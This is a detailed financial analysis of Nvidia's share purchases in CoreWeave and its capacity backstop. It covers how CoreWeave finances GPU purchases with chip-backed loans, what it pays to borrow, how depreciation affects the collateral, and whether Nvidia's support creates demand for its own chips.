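Nvidia has already spent the $2 billion, while the $6.3 billion is roughly the most it might pay by April 2032, so their sum is roughly the maximum Nvidia would spend on the two arrangements. If CoreWeave rents all the covered capacity to others, the arrangements together cost Nvidia $2 billion in cash. If half the capacity goes unrented throughout, they cost about $5.15 billion, and Nvidia can use the unrented half.

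The $8.3 billion total is an even worse measure of what Nvidia could lose. Nvidia would lose all of it only if its new shares became worthless while CoreWeave kept the covered data centers running for years with no other customers, and Nvidia had no use for the computers. But if the shares were worthless, CoreWeave would probably be insolvent, and the order might well have ended.

Smaller losses on both arrangements at once are much more likely, because weak demand for AI computing would hurt both. An investor assessing Nvidia's risk should therefore consider the shares and the backstop together, under several assumptions about demand.

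Nvidia's $6.3 billion order in September 2025 was for computing capacity and gave it no shares, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported it as an investment that acquired a 6.6 percent stake. Nvidia had owned its earlier stake since at least March 2025, and its known share purchases up to then came to about $350 million. Adding the $2 billion January purchase to SiliconANGLE's figure would put Nvidia's spending on CoreWeave shares at $8.3 billion, about three and a half times the known total.

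### Huang's reply to the charge of circular financing

In Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026), the purchase was the latest of the circular deals that had raised AI companies' valuations and fed fears of a bubble. Jensen Huang, who was then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the description. He said that Nvidia invested because it had confidence in such companies and that its money was a small percentage of what they would have to raise. The idea that this was circular, he said, was "ridiculous," as Capacity reported. (Huang no longer held the post by November 2026, when MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026) identified Colette Kress as interim chief executive.)

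Two weeks before the $2 billion purchase nearly doubled Nvidia's shareholding in CoreWeave, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, called claims of circular financing "ridiculous." He said the stake Nvidia already held was "de minimis," or too small to matter, compared with CoreWeave's need for capital (Mishra, *CoreWeave CEO Calls Nvidia Circular Financing Claims 'Ridiculous'*, 2026).

The cost of the planned data centers provides a test of Huang's argument. SiliconANGLE cites an estimate from Barron's that 5 gigawatts would probably cost more than $250 billion, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's share of that would be:

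**$2 billion ÷ (5 gigawatts × $50 billion) = 0.8 percent**

A lower cost estimate barely changes the result. The Brookings figure of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt campus works out to $41 billion per gigawatt, or $205 billion for 5 gigawatts. Nvidia's $2 billion would be about 1 percent of that, so Huang was right that the investment was small relative to the plan.

His argument rebuts the simplest version of the circular-financing accusation, that Nvidia gives CoreWeave money which CoreWeave then spends on Nvidia's chips. Even if CoreWeave spent the entire $2 billion on Nvidia's products, it would still need to get about 99 percent of the cost of 5 gigawatts from other sources.

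The ratio compares a payment Nvidia made in one day with several years of spending on a plan that CoreWeave might never complete. The investment looks larger against a single year's spending. Stanciuc reported in *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* (2026) that CoreWeave expected capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. Nvidia's $2 billion was still only about 5 percent of that, enough for roughly 19 days.

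A more serious problem is that Huang counted only Nvidia's cash. He left out the backstop, any help with land, power and buildings, and any extra money lenders would advance because CoreWeave had more equity.

A small investment can still have a large effect on sales. If IT equipment makes up the same share of costs as in the Brookings estimate, the $250 billion plan would include roughly $165 billion of it, much of it presumably from Nvidia. If the $2 billion led CoreWeave to buy even 5 percent more equipment than it otherwise would have, the extra purchases would exceed $8 billion. Nvidia would then have had an excellent reason to invest, even though its contribution would be only 0.8 percent of the total cost. We can't tell from Huang's figure whether the investment had any such effect.

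### How analysts responded

Several stock analysts became more favorable toward CoreWeave right after the purchase, as might be expected if Nvidia's money mattered mainly because it reassured others. But most of those analysts gave reasons other than the purchase.

DA Davidson, an investment firm, made the biggest change. On January 5, Invezz (2026) reported that the firm's analyst Gil Luria, a longtime critic of CoreWeave, had raised his rating from Underperform to Neutral and his price target from $36 to $68. He pointed to reports that OpenAI might raise up to $100 billion, which would help it pay what it had promised CoreWeave. He still warned that shareholders could face heavy losses, and his new target was below the market price of $79.32.

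On January 26, the day of Nvidia's announcement, DA Davidson upgraded CoreWeave from Neutral to Buy and raised its price target to $110, about three times its level at the start of the month. According to FMP (2026), the firm cited stronger demand for computing and a better chance of events that would ease concerns about CoreWeave's debts and its customers' ability to pay. Nvidia's investment could be one such event, so it may have had some influence on the upgrade.

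Deutsche Bank upgraded CoreWeave from Hold to Buy the same week, citing signs of stronger demand and the possibility that revenue would beat forecasts, as Kumaresan reported in *CoreWeave Gets Wall Street Upgrade As AI Demand Builds* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies, by contrast, cited the expanded Nvidia partnership as well as CoreWeave's growth prospects when it repeated its Buy rating and $120 price target on January 27, according to Barchart (2026). But Jefferies had already recommended the shares, so its comment is not evidence that the deal changed its view.

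### The paper loss

Stanciuc reported that CoreWeave's shares closed at about $48 on December 4, 2026, less than half of either DA Davidson's or Jefferies's January price target. At that price, Nvidia had a large paper loss on the shares it bought in January.

The loss is the number of shares multiplied by the difference between the price Nvidia paid and the current price. Two dates give an idea of its size:

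| Date | Share price | Paper loss on the January shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2026 | Just under $40 at the low | About $1.1 billion |
| December 4, 2026 | About $48 at the close | About $0.9 billion |

The November price comes from 每日经济新闻's *CoreWeave跌幅一度达10%，跌破40美元的IPO发行价* (2026), a Chinese news flash reporting that the shares fell below their $40 offering price during trading. The loss can change quickly. On December 4 alone, a 12.23 percent fall in the shares, reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026), added about $150 million to it.

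Nvidia had lost almost half the money it spent on CoreWeave shares in January, but gains on its older shares would have offset most of that loss. The older shares cost about $350 million and would have been worth nearly $1.2 billion at $48 each. If Nvidia still held everything it reported in January, its whole stake was worth about $2.27 billion, against a total cost of about $2.35 billion.

CoreWeave keeps the $2 billion whatever happens to its share price, but a lower price makes it more expensive to raise money this way again. At $48 a share, the company would have to issue about 42 million new shares to raise another $2 billion, compared with fewer than 23 million in January.

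## How CoreWeave turns Nvidia's backing into chip purchases

CoreWeave pays for most of its chips with loans, but lenders cover only part of each purchase. Money from shareholders such as Nvidia can cover some of the rest, so one dollar from Nvidia may support several dollars of chip orders. A $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave arranged in July 2025 to serve OpenAI shows how this financing works.

### One purchase from contract to repayment

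OpenAI signed its master services agreement with CoreWeave on March 7, 2025, on take-or-pay terms. CoreWeave then moved the business into separate companies. One subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, takes out the loan, and a sister company that shares responsibility for the loan holds the OpenAI contract. This gives the lenders first claim on these companies' assets, ahead of CoreWeave's other creditors. After a default, the lenders could take over the borrowing company with its servers still running, which should be worth more than the used chips alone. CoreWeave also guaranteed the loan, so the lenders can pursue the parent company for any shortfall.

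Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG led the lending. CoreWeave announced an interest rate 4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on the cost of overnight loans secured by US government debt. In its annual report, CoreWeave (2026) put the effective rate, which includes fees, at 9 percent.

The loan is a delayed-draw term loan, which lets CoreWeave borrow in stages as it buys equipment. It had until July 2026 to draw the money and paid 0.5 percent a year on the amount it had not yet borrowed. Borrowing the full $2.6 billion on the first day would have cost about $20 million a month in interest while much of the cash went unused. CoreWeave had drawn $340 million by the end of 2025 and, according to its next quarterly report, $1.7 billion by the end of March 2026.

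The loan agreement refers to servers made by Dell. The loan therefore helps CoreWeave pay Dell, which in turn pays Nvidia for the GPUs.

CoreWeave repays the principal in 53 monthly payments from April 2026 to August 2030. If it had borrowed the full amount by April and repaid it in equal installments, it would owe about $49 million of principal a month, plus almost $20 million of interest in the first month. The actual schedule may differ, since CoreWeave could keep borrowing until July.

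OpenAI's rent is supposed to cover these payments, and the lenders check that it will through tests in CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed on December 31, 2025. From February 2026, the amount billed to OpenAI over three months must reach at least 85 percent of the projected amount. From October 2027, the borrowers' cash must also be at least 1.4 times the interest and principal due.

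The first test compares bills sent in months 1 to 3 with cash expected in months 13 to 15, so OpenAI seems to have about a year to pay each bill. If so, the first loan payments came due before most of the rent arrived, and CoreWeave would have needed other money to make them, such as its own cash or advance payments from OpenAI.

CoreWeave can also pass the billing test by putting its own money into the borrowing company. It can do this every month until October 28, 2026, and in no more than three of any four months after that. Money from a share sale could therefore keep a loan out of default while a data center is late, as well as pay for servers. The lenders were evidently concerned about delays, because they required monthly updates until May 2026, and CoreWeave had to try to get its on-site construction consultant to confirm them.

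### How $2 billion could support $10 billion of purchases

Suppose lenders pay a fixed share of every purchase and shareholders pay the rest. The total that CoreWeave can buy is then:

**purchases = equity ÷ (1 − borrowed share)**

If lenders provide 80 percent of the purchase price, shareholders must provide the other 20 percent, so each dollar of shareholders' money, or equity, supports five dollars of purchases. The table shows this calculation for Nvidia's January 2026 share purchase.

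| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's payment for shares | $2 billion | Reported |
| Part of the payment spent on data centers | All of it | Assumption |
| Borrowed share | 80 percent | Assumption |
| Total purchases | $10 billion | $2 billion ÷ 0.20 |
| Share spent on IT equipment | 67 percent | Brookings estimate for an AI training campus |
| IT equipment bought | $6.7 billion | Upper limit on what reaches Nvidia |

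Nvidia would receive less than $6.7 billion, because server makers keep a margin and other companies supply some of the parts. But equipment probably takes a larger share of CoreWeave's spending than the Brookings estimate implies. At the end of March 2026, technology equipment made up 85 percent of the property and equipment CoreWeave had in service ($26.6 billion of $31.4 billion). At that share, the upper limit on what Nvidia receives would be $8.5 billion.

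With $2 billion of its own money, CoreWeave can buy $5 billion of chips if it borrows 60 percent of the cost, or $20 billion if it borrows 90 percent. Its lenders limit each loan to a percentage of the cost of the GPU servers, but CoreWeave has not published the percentage.

CoreWeave's overall funding suggests that 80 percent is a reasonable guess. Its debt rose from $21.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $35.1 billion at the end of June 2026. The June figure comes from Lockwood's account of its loans. Over the same six months, CoreWeave sold about $3 billion of new shares to Nvidia and Jane Street. Debt therefore provided about 82 percent of the new money from lenders and these two shareholders.

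The formula leaves out customers, who often pay in advance. If a customer's prepayment covered 20 percent of the cost of the servers and lenders advanced the other 80 percent, CoreWeave could buy them without Nvidia's money. CoreWeave held $7.5 billion in customer prepayments at the end of March, far more than Nvidia's $2 billion. Equity alone would not have secured these loans, because the lenders also wanted signed customer contracts. The $10 billion is how much buying Nvidia's money could support, and the amount it caused may be much smaller.

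Still, Nvidia's $2 billion was equal to about a quarter of the $7.7 billion that CoreWeave paid for property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026.

### What CoreWeave paid to borrow

CoreWeave's interest rates track which customers are behind each loan more closely than they track Nvidia's announcements. Some rates did fall after the backstop in September 2025 or the share purchase in January 2026, as might be expected if lenders valued Nvidia's backing.

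| Date | Borrowing | Interest rate | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $2 billion of notes | 9.25 percent | CoreWeave's general credit |
| July 2025 | $1.75 billion of notes | 9.00 percent | CoreWeave's general credit |
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion loan | SOFR + 4.00 points | OpenAI contract, chips, CoreWeave's guarantee |
| September 2025 | $3 billion loan | SOFR + 4.25 points | Borrowing company's assets, CoreWeave's guarantee |
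| March 2026 | $8.5 billion loan | SOFR + 2.25 points on the floating-rate part | Meta contracts and chips |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion loan | SOFR + 4.50 points | Contracts with two customers, chips, CoreWeave's guarantee |
| June 2026 | $1.25 billion of notes | 9.625 percent | CoreWeave's general credit |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion loan | SOFR + 5.50 points | Shorter contracts and chips |

CoreWeave's March 2026 loan had an effective rate of 7 percent, compared with 15 percent on its first chip-backed loan, from 2023. Contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion backed the new loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Meta is a very safe customer, and the loan received an investment-grade rating, meaning the rating agencies considered default unlikely.

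CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points more on its May loan than on the Meta loan seven weeks earlier. Friedman notes in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that the same two banks led both loans, which had much the same structure. But the May loan depended on two large customers without investment-grade ratings. Lenders also wanted a bigger safety margin. The May loan requires cash of 1.35 times the payments due, according to CoreWeave's notice of the deal, while the Meta loan requires 1.15 times, as CoreWeave reported in March.

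The notes in the table are a better test of CoreWeave's own credit, because investors in them have no claim on particular chips or contracts. CoreWeave paid 9.00 percent in July 2025, before the backstop, and 9.625 percent in June 2026, after both the backstop and the share purchase. *CoreWeave, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that CoreWeave also sold €2 billion of notes at 8.5 percent in June, but rates on euro and dollar debt are not directly comparable. The notes show no obvious saving from Nvidia's support, though CoreWeave was borrowing far more by then and might have paid even more without it.

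CoreWeave borrowed cheaply with convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. It sold $2.6 billion of them in December 2025 and $4 billion in April 2026, both at 1.75 percent interest. Investors accepted the low rate because they hoped to profit if the share price rose. The December notes can be exchanged at $107.80 a share.

CoreWeave's debt grew so fast that interest remained a heavy cost even when individual loans became cheaper. CoreWeave (2026) reported net interest expense of $640 million in the second quarter, or 25 percent of revenue, up from $267 million, or 22 percent, a year earlier.

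### Whether lenders count the backstop

CoreWeave could use the backstop by pledging Nvidia's order to lenders as collateral, which would give them a direct claim on Nvidia's payments. Or lenders might feel more comfortable lending because Nvidia is likely to help fill empty data centers. There is little sign of a formal pledge, and only modest evidence that the backstop reassures lenders.

The OpenAI loan closed about six weeks before Nvidia placed its order, so the original lenders could not have relied on that order. The parties could have added it when they amended the loan in December 2025, but they kept OpenAI's agreement as the contract whose revenue counts toward the lenders' tests. The published version of the amendment does not name Nvidia. However, CoreWeave removed some confidential passages before publishing it, and the amendment allows for "any Additional Services Agreement,"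 so a link to Nvidia can't be ruled out.

The two loans that followed in 2026 don't seem to use the backstop either. Meta's contracts support the first. The second relies on customers without investment-grade ratings, which rules out Nvidia because its credit rating is among the highest of any technology company.

CoreWeave (2026) announced that its August 2026 loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. Lenders therefore take the risk that no one will rent the chips in the last two years. Nvidia's order runs until April 2032, several months after the loan should mature, so it would fill this gap if it covered the same chips and CoreWeave pledged it to the lenders. But CoreWeave said the lenders were willing to "underwrite renewal risk" because they were confident in the long-term value of Nvidia's GPUs. They charged 5.5 percentage points above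 SOFR, the widest margin in the table. Nvidia could be one of the unnamed technology companies among the customers, but lenders with a firm promise from Nvidia would presumably have charged less.

Rating agencies assess the whole company, so they could count Nvidia's support in CoreWeave's favor without any pledge. Their first ratings came in May 2025, before the backstop. S&P assigned B+, four levels below investment grade, and cited the Nvidia relationship, according to *CoreWeave receives ’B+’ issuer credit rating at S&P*. Moody's assigned Ba3, three levels below investment grade. *CoreWeave gets Ba3 CFR from Moody’s, $1.5bn senior unsecured notes rated B1* reports that Moody's liked the $26 billion backlog but worried about CoreWeave's heavy debt and its reliance on two customers for 77 percent of 2024 revenue.

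Fitch rated CoreWeave BB-, equivalent to Moody's rating. According to *Fitch awards first-time ’BB-’ rating to CoreWeave, $1.5 billion senior notes included*, Fitch would consider an upgrade if CoreWeave's debt fell below three times its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, or if the company depended less on a few large customers. The backstop could help CoreWeave meet the second condition by letting it serve smaller customers.

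About a year later all three ratings were unchanged, according to Cape Fear Advisors, but S&P had raised its outlook from stable to positive, making an upgrade more likely. AllMind's *CoreWeave outlook revised to positive by S&P, B+ rating affirmed* lists Nvidia's $2 billion investment and CoreWeave's preferential access to GPUs alongside CoreWeave's growing backlog. S&P raised the outlook even though its measure of CoreWeave's debt had nearly tripled in a year, to $29.9 billion. The change is the clearest evidence that Nvidia's support improved CoreWeave's credit, though it concerns Nvidia's investment in shares and CoreWeave's access to GPUs more than the backstop.

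The general reassurance of Nvidia's backing should matter most to investors who depend on CoreWeave for repayment, such as buyers of its notes or lenders whose loans it guarantees. It should matter least for the Meta loan, where CoreWeave guaranteed repayment only if specified "bad acts" occurred. Yet that was the cheapest of the chip-backed loans, so having a strong customer lowered CoreWeave's interest rate more than anything Nvidia had visibly provided.

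### Land, power and shell guarantees

Before CoreWeave can install chips, it needs a site, electricity and an empty data center building, which the industry calls land, power and shell. CoreWeave usually rents from a developer, who borrows to build and relies on CoreWeave's rent to repay the debt.

In June 2026, for example, a subsidiary of the developer Prime Data Centers sought about $850 million from bond investors for a data center leased entirely to CoreWeave. Cape Fear Advisors puts the rent at about $2.2 billion over 15 years. Investors in a project like this have to trust a tenant with a low credit rating to keep paying rent for more years than the company has existed.

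Under a land, power and shell guarantee, Nvidia promises to cover specified lease or power payments if its customer defaults, which AllMind compares to cosigning a loan. Suppose Nvidia guaranteed up to $850 million of CoreWeave's rent on a building financed with bonds. If CoreWeave defaulted, the landlord could collect up to that amount from Nvidia and use it to pay the bondholders. Bond investors could therefore accept a lower interest rate, or finance a building they would otherwise have refused.

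Under the capacity backstop, Nvidia pays CoreWeave and gets computing in return. A lease guarantee has Nvidia pay the landlord if CoreWeave fails to, and Nvidia might get nothing in return unless the contract lets it take over the lease.

A lease guarantee can also help a developer start building years before any capacity exists for Nvidia to buy. It doesn't pay for chips, but a company that gets a powered building sooner can order its GPUs sooner.

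The plans that Nvidia and CoreWeave announced in January 2026 did not mention Nvidia guaranteeing CoreWeave's rent. Where the terms of CoreWeave's leases are public, CoreWeave provides the financial support itself. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade* describes changes to leases on 250 megawatts of data centers. CoreWeave gave the landlord a $50 million letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay, and guarantees that take effect only in certain circumstances. CoreWeave had $314 million in letters of credit in total at the end of March 2026, mostly to support leases. Nvidia may have guaranteed CoreWeave's rent privately, or may do so later, but these arrangements are not evidence of either.

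### Whether the machines earn more than the debt costs

Borrowing makes sense for CoreWeave only if the machines it buys earn enough to repay the loans. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Circular Financing, and One Company in the Middle of It*, calculated that the machines in service produced cash equal to 8.968 percent a year of the money invested in them, while CoreWeave's newest debt carried 9.12 percent interest. At those rates, $100 of machines bought entirely with new debt would bring in $8.97 a year, 15 cents less than the interest.

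That gap is too small to support a conclusion. The calculation compares the average return on all the machines with the cost of only the newest borrowing. CoreWeave's debt as a whole cost about 8.3 percent a year in the first quarter of 2026, or about 9.0 percent including the cost of arranging it. The average return and the average cost are almost equal.

The return also depends on which earnings and assets are counted. CoreWeave had an operating loss of $144 million in the first quarter, after $1.15 billion of depreciation and amortization. Before those charges, it earned about $1 billion. At that rate, a full year's earnings would equal 12.8 percent of the $31.4 billion of property and equipment in service, or 9.8 percent if unfinished construction is included. Cape Fear Advisors may have used a later period or a stricter definition of cash, but its method can't support a figure with three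 decimal places.

Both returns are far too low to repay the loans, which is a much bigger problem than the 15 cents. Suppose CoreWeave buys a $100 machine with an $80 loan and repays it evenly over 53 months at 9 percent interest. In the first year it would owe about $18 of principal and $6.40 of interest, far more than the $9 or even $13 the machine might bring in. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that interest and principal across the whole company exceed the cash from the machines by $2 billion to $5 billion a year.

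Lenders expect more from the contracts they finance. To pass the 1.4 test on the OpenAI loan, the $100 machine would have to bring in about $34 a year. CoreWeave's estimate that it recovers its outlay in two and a half years implies a close figure of $40 a year.

Rapid growth could explain much of the difference between $34 and $13. CoreWeave's property and equipment in service grew from $24.6 billion to $31.4 billion during the first quarter, so many machines had brought in rent for only a few weeks. The company also pays for buildings before customers arrive, and for engineers and head-office staff whose pay a single loan does not have to cover. If growth is the main cause, the company-wide return should rise when expansion slows. If the return stays low even then, the contracts are less profitable than the lenders assumed.

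CoreWeave depends on raising more money. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave raised about $20 billion from lenders and investors in the first half of 2026, roughly four dollars for every dollar it billed.

### Why depreciation threatens the collateral

CoreWeave assumes that its technology equipment will last six years. It assumed five until 2023, when it attributed the change to better hardware, software and data center design. Spreading the $26.6 billion of technology equipment evenly over six years gives a depreciation charge of $4.4 billion a year. Over five years, the charge would be $5.3 billion, which would make CoreWeave's reported losses about $900 million a year larger. Its cash would be the same, because it has already paid for the machines or owes money on them.

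A lender cares more about what the chips would sell for. The next table tracks the same $80 loan on a $100 machine. It compares the unpaid balance with the machine's value in CoreWeave's accounts and with its market value under two hypothetical rates of decline.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Value in the accounts | Market value, falling 30% a year | Market value, falling 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
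| 1 | $62 | $83 | $70 | $55 |
| 2 | $44 | $67 | $49 | $30 |
| 3 | $26 | $50 | $34 | $17 |
| 4 | $8 | $33 | $24 | $9 |

If the machine's market value falls by 30 percent a year, it always stays above the loan balance, because CoreWeave repays quickly. If it falls by 45 percent a year, the machine is worth less than the loan balance for the first three years, by about $14 at the end of the second, even though its value in the accounts is still high.

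The shortfall does no harm while the customer keeps paying. But OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump, when other companies would also be trying to sell or rent out unwanted GPUs. The contract and the chips that protect the lender could therefore lose value at the same time.

Nvidia also has some influence over how fast the chips lose value, because its yearly releases push down the rent on older ones. As Cape Fear Advisors notes, Nvidia has advertised efficiency gains of up to 25 times from one generation to the next. Nvidia gains from selling new chips, but they weaken the collateral for the loans that paid for the previous ones.

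In a July 2026 study of loans backed by AI chips, KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, listed resale value and the chance of finding new tenants among lenders' main considerations. Both matter especially for CoreWeave's August 2026 loan. If CoreWeave borrowed the full $2.6 billion and repaid it evenly over five years, it would still owe about $1 billion after three years, when the average customer contract would have ended. Lenders would then depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for three-year-old chips.

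## Whether Nvidia's support creates demand for its chips

People who accuse Nvidia of circular financing often treat four different claims as one. Nvidia's support for CoreWeave may create chip sales that would not otherwise exist, or it may only bring later sales forward. It may move the risk of unsold capacity from CoreWeave's lenders to Nvidia. It may also raise both companies' share prices.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose Nvidia's backing lets CoreWeave buy $1 billion of chips in 2026 that it would otherwise have bought in 2027. The backing raises Nvidia's revenue by $1 billion in 2026 and lowers it by the same amount in 2027, but CoreWeave buys no more chips in total. If CoreWeave would have bought the chips in 2026 anyway, but with a more expensive loan, the backing changes only who bears the risk and at what price.

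| Claim about Nvidia's support | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It creates new sales | CoreWeave cuts its orders when the support stops, and nobody else takes the chips | CoreWeave finds the money elsewhere, or other buyers take the chips |
| It brings sales forward | Early deliveries, then a drop in orders | Orders keep growing after the early deliveries |
| It moves risk from lenders to Nvidia | Lenders have a claim on Nvidia's payments, or lend on better terms because of them | Lenders rely on other customers and charge the same as before |
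| It raises share prices | Shares jump on unexpected news of support and stay higher | Shares do not react, or soon fall back |

### The accusation of synthetic demand

The day after Nvidia and CoreWeave announced the $2 billion share purchase, Surbhi Jain described the skeptics' theory in *Is Nvidia Investing In CoreWeave, Or Its Own Next Quarter?* (2026). According to this theory, Nvidia's money and a secure supply of GPUs help CoreWeave borrow, CoreWeave spends the loans on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia reports the revenue. Jain called this "synthetic demand." The investment research firm Morningstar made a milder argument, that Nvidia's investments might let CoreWeave expand further and so buy more GPUs.

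Jay Goldberg of Seaport, a brokerage, has been the most persistent critic among Wall Street analysts. When Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, Goldberg compared the deal to having your parents co-sign your first mortgage, according to Axios' *Nvidia's $100B OpenAI investment fuels AI bubble fears* (2025). The comparison fits both the claim about new sales and the claim about risk, because parents who co-sign may make the purchase possible or may only get their child a better interest rate on a house the child could have bought anyway.

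Later in 2025 Goldberg was more direct about demand, saying he saw growing signs that it was becoming "harder and harder" to find buyers for Nvidia's chips and to finance their purchases, according to Stocktwits. By then he had raised his price target for Nvidia from $100 to $140, although the share price had barely moved since September. He still had the only sell rating on the stock.

Ed Zitron's paid essay *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)* has a fictional Jensen Huang boast of making huge GPUs for AI labs that can't afford them. Zitron is joking, but he is also making a serious argument about whether the buyers have the money.

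### How the companies reply

In November 2025, Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page memo denying that it engaged in vendor financing. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* reports that the memo was a response to a little-known newsletter writer who had compared Nvidia with Enron and Lucent. The denial is hard to accept on the ordinary meaning of "vendor financing", because Nvidia had already bought shares in CoreWeave, a large customer, and promised to pay for some of its unsold capacity.

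A year later Nvidia described its support more openly. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that many neoclouds and AI labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. In response, Nvidia had made arrangements to help some of them secure land, power and data center space, MarketWatch reported. Kress was talking about customers in general, and she promised that Nvidia would be selective. Still, her statement is the best evidence from Nvidia itself that some of its customers' growth depends on its help.

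CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, has answered mostly by pointing to demand. In December 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that "circular" was the wrong way to look at the deals, because companies were cooperating to deal with a severe shortage. In March 2026 he told CNBC that companies were buying AI infrastructure because of demand and that such partnerships were not unusual (Rounak Jain, *CoreWeave CEO Reportedly Dismisses 'Circular Investment' Concerns*). As a founder and shareholder, Intrator has an interest in persuading people of this.

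Intrator's argument shows at most that people want the computing, not that CoreWeave could have paid for the chips on its own. Even if Meta were eager to rent every GPU that CoreWeave installs, CoreWeave might still need help to buy them, because it pays for chips years before it has collected enough rent to cover their cost.

In August 2026, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion over time from outside investors. SiliconANGLE commented that "independent capital is not independent demand." Outside money can pay for more data centers, but it doesn't show that anyone will rent them.

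Max Kettner, a strategist at the bank HSBC, did not see why circular investment was a problem. He told Axios in September 2025 that if Nvidia was paying its customers to buy equipment and spending eventually went too far, Nvidia could just stop. Nvidia can stop buying shares, but the capacity backstop commits it until April 2032, and a supplier can't withdraw a lease guarantee when the market declines.

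Surbhi Jain notes that Nvidia's supporters also say it is securing a sales channel. This may be a good reason to invest, but it hardly rebuts the critics, because a company usually pays for a sales channel when it expects to sell more as a result.

### Critics who doubt CoreWeave's profits

Several prominent critics have made a different complaint, that CoreWeave's business earns too little. CoreWeave's shares fell 6 percent in a day when DA Davidson's Gil Luria repeated his Underperform rating in June 2025, according to *CoreWeave falls as DA Davidson projects equity worth less than $5/share* (2025). In November 2025 he told BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2025) that the business was "not worth scaling" and that its debts and delays could destroy shareholder value.

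DA Davidson became more positive about CoreWeave in January 2026, when demand looked stronger and OpenAI seemed more likely to pay, but it had returned to a neutral position by May. It was hopeful about demand for rented computing but doubted that CoreWeave could earn enough, given its margins and heavy borrowing. The firm's reasons for changing its view mostly concerned CoreWeave's customers and returns, so they provide little evidence about whether Nvidia was creating demand.

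Jim Chanos, a short seller known for predicting Enron's collapse, has similarly argued that neoclouds in general pay more for capital than they earn on their equipment, even if it lasts eight or ten years, according to Oninvest. In June 2026 he compared AI spending to the telecom boom of 1999 and 2000, and 24/7 Wall St. (2026) listed CoreWeave among the stocks that might suffer if he was right. Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that new chips make old ones obsolete before the old ones have paid for themselves. Nvidia replied that its chips can last more than six years.

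Short sellers profit when the shares they have bet against fall, so they gain if other investors come to share their doubts. That is a reason to check their arguments, and events in 2026 have weakened Burry's. CoreWeave's managers said that rental prices for its older Ampere and Hopper GPUs were 30 to 50 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). The managers gave these figures on an earnings call and have not published a price index, but nearly obsolete chips would not be getting more expensive to rent.

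If Luria and Chanos are right about the returns, ordinary investors should eventually stop paying for CoreWeave's growth. Nvidia has more reason to continue, because it also profits from selling the chips. Its paper loss on the January shares was about $0.9 billion in early December 2026. Assuming Nvidia keeps 75 cents of each dollar of sales as gross profit, an extra $1.2 billion of chip sales would offset that loss.

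### How much CoreWeave would have bought anyway

To test the claim that Nvidia's support creates new sales, we need to compare what CoreWeave bought with what it would have bought without the support:

**sales caused by support = CoreWeave's purchases from Nvidia × share it could not have financed without Nvidia**

Nobody outside the companies knows either number, but the first has an upper limit. CoreWeave expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia interim CEO says 'we’ve got this' as company looks to future*). At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $463 billion. Even if all $39 billion went to Nvidia, and CoreWeave could have financed none of it without Nvidia's support, that support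 would account for about 8.4 percent of Nvidia's sales.

This limit is a little too low for calendar 2026, because Nvidia sold less earlier in the year. CoreWeave's spending is also uneven. It reported $14.5 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, equal to 12.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its nearest quarter.

In other respects the limit is far too high, because CoreWeave's capital spending includes construction, electrical equipment and parts from other suppliers, and server makers keep a margin. The table therefore also shows the results if Nvidia receives two-thirds of the $39 billion, or $26 billion. The two-thirds share is a guess.

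| Share CoreWeave could not have financed | Sales caused, if Nvidia receives $39 billion | Sales caused, if Nvidia receives $26 billion | Highest possible share of Nvidia's yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $2.0 billion | $1.3 billion | 0.4 percent |
| 10 percent | $3.9 billion | $2.6 billion | 0.8 percent |
| 25 percent | $9.8 billion | $6.5 billion | 2.1 percent |
| 50 percent | $19.5 billion | $13 billion | 4.2 percent |
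| 100 percent | $39 billion | $26 billion | 8.4 percent |

Counting only Nvidia's cash gives roughly the 5 percent row. Nvidia's $2 billion share purchase would pay for about 5 percent of CoreWeave's 2026 spending, which was Huang's point when he called the investment small.

The higher rows depend on how much borrowing that cash made possible. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* that Nvidia's equity helps neoclouds pay the part of a GPU purchase that lenders usually won't cover. If lenders cover 80 percent of the cost, $2 billion can support $10 billion of purchases, or about 26 percent of CoreWeave's spending.

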